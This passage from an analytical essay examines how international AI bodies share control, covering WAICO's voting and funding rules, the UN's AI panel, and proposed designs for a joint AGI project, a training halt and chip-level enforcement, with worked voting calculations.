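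The rival banks don't always have fairer rules. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa gave themselves equal votes when they founded the New Development Bank in 2014, but China took a blocking share in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank soon afterwards. Druschke and Nievas calculate that China has an average of 5.28 per cent of the votes across eleven regional and other development banks, almost the same as the United States, with 5.39 per cent. At the IMF, the United States has nearly three times China's votes. China has gained more formal influence by founding and joining other banks than by asking for a larger share of the IMF.

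Few states could do the same. A new bank needs capital, and a rival AI laboratory would need chips, so poor states would usually need a rich sponsor, which would ask for control in return. Poor states might still benefit from competition between sponsors, because the sponsors would need members. China's proposed WAICO could give them that leverage even if they never joined.

Competition between institutions would do more harm to a limit on AI training than to development lending. Two development banks can lend side by side, and their competition may get borrowers better terms. If two AI bodies set different limits, developers could move to states with the looser limit, and both bodies would be under pressure to relax theirs. A leading power therefore has a practical reason to offer terms that other states consider fair, even if it could force them to accept less.

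### When the risk falls on everyone

Suppose an American company wants to train a model that might cause a global disaster. Assume that the total expected benefit is 100 units, of which the United States would get 40. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so assume it would bear 4 per cent of the expected harm. Each side considers only its own people.

| Expected harm | Net gain for the United States | Net gain for everyone else | Net gain for the world |
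|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| 80 | 37 | −17 | 20 |
| 500 | 20 | −420 | −400 |
| 1,500 | −20 | −1,380 | −1,400 |

The United States would approve the training even if the expected harm were nearly ten times the benefit. The rest of the world would make the opposite mistake in the second row by rejecting a model worth building. That mistake is smaller and easier to fix, since the United States could pay the others 17 units and still gain. When the harm is 500, no payment would make the training acceptable to both sides.

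A shared risk strengthens the claim that people who could be harmed should have a say, especially over decisions to loosen a limit. It also makes the stakes more equal between people, but not between states, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill about 145,000 times as many Indians as Tuvaluans. A shared risk therefore supports votes by population better than one vote per state.

The case is weaker for risks that are less evenly spread. A cyberattack by an AI system might do the most damage in countries with poor defences, while job losses might fall mostly on countries with many office workers. Governments may also disagree in good faith about the probability of a disaster, and the state with the best evidence might not be the one with the most at stake.

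A stronger moral case for equality does not necessarily produce a more equal bargain. In the original three-state example, the Shapley value gave A 60 per cent of the control. If the danger of uncontrolled AI reduced each state's outside option by 10 units, A would have 40 and the others nothing. The Shapley value would still give A 60 per cent, and the most A could demand would rise from 80 per cent to nearly all the control. A would lose its advantage only if the danger also eliminated the extra value A could get on its own. If all three outside options fell to zero, the Shapley value would give each state a third.

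## How the first AI bodies divide control

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

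SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 participating countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or South Korea.

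### WAICO's voting rules

According to the legal scholar Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO has only two organs: a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council can meet if at least two thirds of the member states attend. It decides by consensus, but if that "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. No member has extra votes, a veto or a reserved seat.

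Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision with 29 members, and that a single vote could with three. Both figures are too low if everyone present votes. He seems to have taken two thirds of two thirds of the membership and rounded only at the end, but the quorum must first be rounded up to a whole number of members. Two thirds of 29 is 19.3, so 20 members must attend, and two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 must vote in favour. With three members, two must attend and both must vote in favour.

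| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 193 (every UN member) | 129 | 86 | 129 |

Abstentions could greatly lower these numbers. International bodies usually treat abstaining members as present but not voting. If 26 of the 38 members attended and 20 of them abstained, four votes to two would be enough. In a body of three, one member could decide alone if the only other member present abstained. The Council's rules of procedure could prevent this by setting a minimum number of votes in favour.

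China has one vote in 38, or 2.6 per cent. If every member attends, it needs 12 allies to block a proposal. The Council also cannot decide anything if 13 members stay away.

### Three ratifications

The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported that China was the first member to do so. At that point, the treaty needed two more ratifications.

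Such a low threshold gets the organisation started quickly, but it favours whoever ratifies early. Suppose China and two close partners are the only members for the first year. Any two of them could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, elect the chairperson and set the scale of dues. Signatories that ratified later would have equal votes, but they would need a two-thirds majority to change those rules without consensus. In a full Council of 38, China and 12 others could block any such change. Magliveras presumes that the organisers hope for nearly simultaneous ratifications, which would avoid the problem. The first three members could also postpone the main decisions until more had joined.

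A member can leave on at least a year's written notice but must still pay any dues it owes. Equal votes, no veto and a legal right to leave are the combination one would expect from Daßler and colleagues' findings on exit clauses.

### Who pays

Members' annual dues don't affect their votes. The Council will set the dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. There are ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

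WAICO can also take money from other sources, including companies, individuals, international organisations and governments, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. If it also covers members, China could pay for programmes of its choice on top of its dues.

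Chinese sources could provide most of WAICO's budget while China holds only 2.6 per cent of the votes. Suppose China pays 50 units in dues and the other 37 members pay an average of 5 each, so that China provides 21 per cent of the 235 units. If Chinese companies gave another 265 units, Chinese sources would provide 63 per cent of the budget. Thirteen members could refuse the companies' money, but WAICO would then lose more than half its budget.

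### A hard case for V2

China is by far the strongest AI power in WAICO. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before President Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference, and in August the model ranked third on one index of leading models, behind two American ones. No other member has a comparable model. V2, the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as contributors become more unequal, would predict that China asked for more votes than the other members and got them.

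It had plausible reasons for doing so. China has about 43 per cent of the people in the 37 states that SESEC lists, so votes by population alone would have given it a veto over any two-thirds decision. The Chinese government also doesn't object to unequal votes in general, since it took a blocking share in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB).

WAICO seems less unusual given Blake and Payton's data, in which large general-purpose bodies usually had equal votes. But that pattern only describes what founders chose. It doesn't explain why China, which proposed WAICO, wrote its first plans and offered to host it, did not ask for more control.

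### Equality as a way to attract members

China may have offered equal votes to attract as many members as possible. Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO accepts less agreement among its members in exchange for broader membership, because it has no values test for entry. Equal votes suit this approach, since unequal votes would be awkward for a body that claims to correct an unequal distribution of AI.

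Before the signing, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) predicted that China would use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. General Assembly decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting, so 65 of the 193 members can block one if all vote. WAICO's 38 members would make up more than half of those 65 if they voted together, though there is no evidence yet that they would. Basu also noted that developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing China's wider vision, which gave China a reason to make joining easy.

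The AIIB fits this explanation poorly. Britain, Germany and France joined it despite China's veto, which shows that states will join a Chinese-led body on unequal terms if it offers them something valuable. And Belarus, Cuba and Russia would probably have joined WAICO under almost any voting rule.

### Control through the headquarters and money

China might also have given up votes because it expected to lead through the informal control that Stone describes. The Secretariat will be in Shanghai, so China will have the host's usual advantage in staffing, and Chinese companies will be nearby. One of WAICO's functions is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, and China will be the main supplier. Another is to align members' governance rules and technical standards.

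CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects expert views on the organization. In it, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions gradually shape what counts as good practice by training officials, convening governments and coordinating research. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If they are right, a member could vote as it liked in the Council and still end up with Chinese standards because its ministries use Chinese systems and its officials trained in China.

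China also keeps direct control of much of its contribution. At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. Chatham House reports that China plans to provide them through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and BRICS. If so, WAICO's Council would have no vote on who gets a place.

So far, this is evidence only of an opportunity for capture. WAICO can't have been captured yet because it has not begun work. It was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote, and Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, observed in August that little was known about the organisation.

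### A Council with little to decide

The simplest explanation is that China risks almost nothing by being outvoted. Magliveras lists WAICO's functions as cooperation, training, shared practices and the coordination of standards, all limited to civilian AI. He describes no power that would let the Council cap a Chinese company's training runs, inspect its data centres or hand its chips to another member. To Blablová, WAICO seems mostly to bring together activities that China already carries out with individual countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity.

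This explanation is the strongest on present evidence because it also accounts for the AIIB. A bank's board can lend a shareholder's capital to a bad project, so the largest shareholder wants a veto. WAICO's Council can at worst adopt a recommendation that China dislikes or waste some of its dues. V2 may still hold in a narrower form, in which large contributors ask for more control over decisions that can cause them losses.

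But the Council's lack of power explains only why China could accept equal votes. China could just as easily have taken a few extra votes, and its wish to attract members reasonably explains why it didn't. These explanations can all be partly true, and a record of smooth consensus in the Council would be consistent with each of them.

The treaty's drafting history would be the best evidence of why China accepted equal votes. If China first proposed a veto or weighted votes and dropped them because other governments objected, it accepted equality to get those governments to sign. If it never proposed either, it either preferred other forms of control or saw nothing worth controlling. The published accounts of the treaty don't establish which of these happened.

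The Secretariat's first few years will provide evidence on informal control, such as the number of Chinese nationals in senior posts, the share of the budget that comes from China and its companies, and how often the Council changes a proposal before adopting it. A foreign head, mixed staff and broad funding would count against the idea that China meant to rule through the Secretariat. The opposite result would be more ambiguous, since a host country with many AI engineers would supply much of the staff anyway.

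A change in the Council's powers would be the best test of whether its current powers are too weak to matter. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. Suppose members proposed binding safety standards for open-weight models, which Chinese companies export in large numbers. If China then asked for a veto, that would indicate it had accepted equal votes because little was at stake. If it kept equal votes, lost the vote and complied, that would be a counterexample to V2.

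### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has created two AI bodies, both open to the United States. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities and risks in annual reports. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss cooperation, and first met in July 2026.

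States appoint the panel's members as a group rather than one by one. In draft terms from June 2025, the United Nations (2025) proposed that the Secretary-General hold an open call for candidates and then recommend a closed list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint. He would consider expertise, regional and gender balance, and nominations from governments. The actual selection broadly followed this plan. According to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, there were more than 2,600 candidates, and two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them independently. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments.

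The Secretary-General and the reviewers therefore hold most of the control, since they chose fewer than one in 60 candidates. Once the list was closed, a government that disliked one name could do little except oppose all 40. This protects the experts from bargaining between states, but it also gives a leading AI power no more formal say over the list than any other state.

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the Assembly had voted at all.

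The United States objected strongly to the panel's creation even though the panel can only write reports, which is a reason not to conclude from WAICO that leading powers don't mind equal votes in weak bodies. Extra votes might not have changed the American position. Basu describes an American policy that puts winning the AI race first, promotes American chips and models abroad, and treats diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. A government with those aims may dislike an authoritative report on AI risks no matter who chooses its authors.

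China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the main channel for AI governance. China and Zambia, both founding members of WAICO, chair a group of about 80 countries and UN entities that works on building AI capacity. China supports equal votes for states in bodies where it expects to be in the majority. The United States supported one vote per state more readily in the UN's early years, when it usually won votes there.

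### The request at Bridgetown

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, Guterres asked governments for an AI framework within a year, and small states asked for a voice in it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to finish the work.

The Global Dialogue already gives small states a place in the discussion. WAICO offers them a full vote, so Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 people, has the same vote there as China. Neither gives small states any say over what American companies build, and those companies hold most of the world's AI compute.

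The one-year deadline makes the choice between voting and consensus important. If the Assembly voted on a framework as it voted on the panel, small states could pass it by a huge majority, but the United States might ignore it. If governments waited for consensus, the United States could hold out past the deadline or ask for weaker terms in exchange for its agreement, and small states would not get the framework they wanted despite having a say in the negotiations.

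## How proposed AI bodies would divide control

WAICO and the UN's AI bodies can't stop a company from training a model, which makes it easier for their members to accept equal votes. Researchers have proposed bodies with far more power, some to build the most advanced AI and others to halt its development. Most of these proposals would let the United States block anything important, but they differ on whether it could also act alone.

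### A joint project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows from Intelsat to design a joint project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is a work in progress, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join later.

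| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders | 15% together |
| All states in good standing | 10% together |
| Later buyers, including governments and companies | 23% together |

Votes are allocated according to equity, but companies and individuals who hold equity get no votes. The other voters have a combined share of at most 48 per cent, so the United States can decide ordinary matters alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it must follow, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block any of these decisions because the other voters cannot reach two thirds without it.

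Forethought gives the United States a majority because it doubts the country would otherwise join, and because the likely alternative is American dominance with no say for other countries. In return for sharing some control, the United States would get money, foreign researchers and first claim on scarce chips. The chip-supplying countries could also threaten to withhold equipment if the United States went ahead without them.

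If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders hold 15 in total, so it would need all of them or some support from other states. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal does not specify how to count non-voting equity, and this could remove the constraint.

| Equity that counts | Total points | US share | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
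|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No, it is 14.7 points short |
| Members' equity, if governments buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | No, it is 8 points short |
| All states' equity, if companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Members' equity, if companies buy all 23 points | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States passes two thirds once the total falls to 78 points or fewer. That could happen on the first day, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages and only 77 would have owners before the first sale. The only remaining check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four could block it. On the Banzhaf index, each partner would have 9.4 per cent of the power and the United States 24.9 per cent, so power would be divided much more evenly than equity.

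The draft treaty, however, leaves out this check. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments, so the United States, with 67.5 per cent, could amend the treaty alone. The other founders could prevent this by insisting that the treaty itself include the founders' count. They could also copy Intelsat's early rule, which required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member.

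Votes would not help the partners if the United States took over the computers, half of which would be on its territory. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in the data centres. It also proposes encrypting each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dividing them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

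These safeguards could redistribute power as much as the votes do. If any one leader could use the switches, New Zealand, with perhaps 2 per cent of the equity, could halt the whole project. If several leaders had to act together, the United States might have time to disconnect the switches. Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run.

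States outside the project would be in good standing if they did not train models above 10^27 operations without permission and did not attack members. States in good standing would get restricted access to the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the reserved 10 per cent of equity. Half of this equity would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. If about 190 states shared it, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the project's total equity and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. The draft treaty gives only members influence over decisions, and members would vote on who was in good standing. An outside state could therefore lose its access, its income and all AI-related trade in a vote it could not take part in.

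Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control. It is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's founders had expected the American lead in satellite communications to shrink, but a project that built AGI might widen the American lead in AI. The United States would then have less reason to give up its majority.

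### Two vetoes over a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping the race to build superintelligence instead of developing it jointly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10^22.

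A technical body would track chips, check training and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, would sit above it. The council would appoint the technical body's head, approve special inspections and set the budget, which council members would pay. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

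Scher and colleagues chose these two because they lead in AI and no agreement could work without both. They also want rule changes to require the agreement of as few parties as possible. The council could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, but each addition would make agreement harder. If each member independently accepted 80 per cent of proposed changes, a council of two would adopt 64 per cent of them, a council of five 33 per cent and a council of ten 11 per cent.

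Vetoes are less worrying here than on the Security Council because the agreement starts with a strict limit. If the two countries deadlock, that limit stays in place, and neither can loosen it alone. Better algorithms would still weaken the limit, by a factor of three each year on the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

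The vetoes do more harm to inspections. The council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's intelligence services to watch the other.

Other members would have obligations but no vote. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a French laboratory would need the consent of two foreign governments. France might at most be invited to speak at the council. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions. They acknowledge that militarily or economically powerful states would join only if it suited their interests.

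*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a very different council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and a conference of all the parties would elect ten more members. Each of the 15 members would have one vote. Eight votes could approve an inspection, so the elected members could send inspectors to an American data centre over the objections of all five permanent members. If all ten elected members agreed, they could also appoint the agency's head, which requires ten votes.

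Most governments would probably prefer this council, but the United States and China would have little reason to sign. Those two might accept the terms of the other draft, which all other countries would then have to obey.

### Chips that enforce the decision

Both drafts depend on governments to carry out decisions they may have opposed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building part of that enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could check what the chip was doing and block any computation that broke the rules. The processor would accept new rules only if they were validly and digitally signed by whoever had the right to set them, which could be a group of states. The chip would stop working unless the processor installed regular updates, perhaps every three months.

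*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design in which every member of a small group of major states or blocs must approve each change with a signature, so each has a veto. Smaller states could share a signature as a bloc.

Expiring rules make such a veto unusually dangerous. If a state refuses to sign a treaty amendment, the old treaty stays in force, but here a refusal could let the current rules expire and shut down AI chips everywhere. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. If two of three were needed, two states could threaten the third with a shutdown.

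The alternative is to adopt a change when it gets k of n votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, opponents need four votes to block, or n − k + 1 in general. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but three opponents would leave seven votes, which is enough to pass.) A major state with fewer votes than that would run a serious risk, because the others could slow down a type of chip it relied on or threaten new rules to make it share its technology.

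A baseline ruleset could reduce that risk. When a chip's rules expired, the chip would fall back to a permanent, restrictive set that still let it do small-scale computing and perhaps run approved models. Suppose a state values its chips at 100 units a year under the current rules and 60 under the baseline. Suppose also that the other states want to adopt a new rule that it opposes.

| Voting system | Least the state could end up with | Can the others go ahead? |
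|---|---|---|
| The state has a veto | 100 | No |
| k of n, without a baseline | 0 | Yes |
| k of n, with a baseline | 60 | Yes |

The state would accept a safety rule that left it with 90 units but reject one that left it with 50 and use the baseline instead. The baseline limits the state's loss to 40 units and lets the others go ahead, whereas a veto would protect it by keeping everybody under the old rules.

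The baseline protects the leading AI powers least. A country that mainly runs existing models might keep 90 of its 100 units under the baseline, while one that trains the most advanced models might keep 30. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes because they would find indefinite exclusion from frontier research unacceptable. They also warn that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

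The most serious objection is that the protection might fail for only one side. A state that secretly learned to bypass the device could use its own chips without limits and then, if it had a veto, block any attempt to fix the rules that still bound everyone else. Even the possibility of this might keep major states from joining. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported their use, because each side could respond as soon as it caught the other cheating.

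Changing who holds the vetoes could also be difficult, since manufacturers would install the approvers' digital keys when they assembled each device. However, chips wear out, so a state that lost its lead might keep its veto over old chips but fail to get its key into new ones. The Security Council's founders provided no similar way for a veto to lapse as a state lost power.

### Control without votes in an international body

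Belfield considers three voting rules for a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the IMF. All three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. Belfield compares this arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partners with different contributions, access to technology and places in the queue.

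Allies would then have to rely on the terms they negotiated before joining and on the threat to leave. If the project cost $300 billion and an ally paid 3 per cent, its departure would leave a gap of $9 billion, which the United States could probably fill. If that ally were the Netherlands and it also stopped supplying lithography machines, the machines would be much harder to replace than the money. Partners that supply something scarce would therefore have control whatever they pay, but their threat to leave would weaken once the equipment they helped to fund was in the United States. Their alternative, a European and East Asian project, would be much worse because Japan and South Korea depend on American defence.

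For a wider membership, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards, monitor compliance and share benefits. Under a separate agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. Chip-exporting states would therefore enforce the agency's decisions, and could undermine them by supplying a state that had failed or refusing one that had passed. A later version could require several parties to approve a training run before the chips would start it, which Belfield likens to distributing a veto.

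*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI development to companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. In a later version of the paper, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo". Shares could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. If a company issued 900,000 shares with 1 vote, 99,000 with 10 votes and 1,000 with 1,000 votes, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have 35 per cent of the votes and 0.1 per cent of the profits. A foreign government that bought 20 per cent of the company, all in one-vote shares, would have 7 per cent of the votes.

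The United States, as the host government, could block a product or halt development under its own laws, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home, apply diplomatic pressure or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Nobody could force the United States to keep its promise, so foreign shareholders would depend heavily on American investors sharing their interest in property rights.

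Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, owned all of the project in equal shares, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The comparison is fair for profits, but 1,000-vote shares would make control far more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom also accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

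### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who can act alone? | Who can block? | What do outsiders get? | How does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's AGI project | The US, on ordinary matters | The US, or any four other founders, on major decisions | A little equity and restricted access to models | By a major decision, with permanent terms due by 2045 at the latest |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Nobody, except in a 30-day emergency | The US or China | Permitted uses of AI, but no vote for members off the council | By agreement between the US and China at first |
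| 15-seat council | Nobody, except in a 30-day emergency | Eight members, or six on two-thirds questions | One vote per member state in the conference | The conference revises the annexes if the council recommends it |
| Chip rules signed by all approvers | Nobody | Any approver | Perhaps a shared signature for small states | New keys in new chips |
| Chip rules by k of n, with a baseline | Nobody | Holders of n − k + 1 votes | Basic computing under the baseline | By renegotiating the votes |
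| Belfield's partnership | The US | The US, while allies can only leave | Chips, if they meet the agency's standards | By negotiation with the US |
| Bostrom's company | A shareholder majority, within the host's laws | The host government | Shares, if they can afford them | By changing the company's charter or the host's laws |

The United States could act alone only under the designs for building AI, where speed matters and it would supply most of the resources. The designs for restraining AI give it at most a right to block decisions, which is about as much control as its own restraint would justify.

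A halt could also come before or after a joint project. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their restrictions once a globally monitored development project existed. China would then have a veto over ending the halt while it negotiated the project's terms, and would be unlikely to accept a 52 per cent share for the United States. If the American-led project came first, China could join only by buying a share later. Even if it bought all 23 percentage points on offer, it could not block a two-thirds decision by itself.
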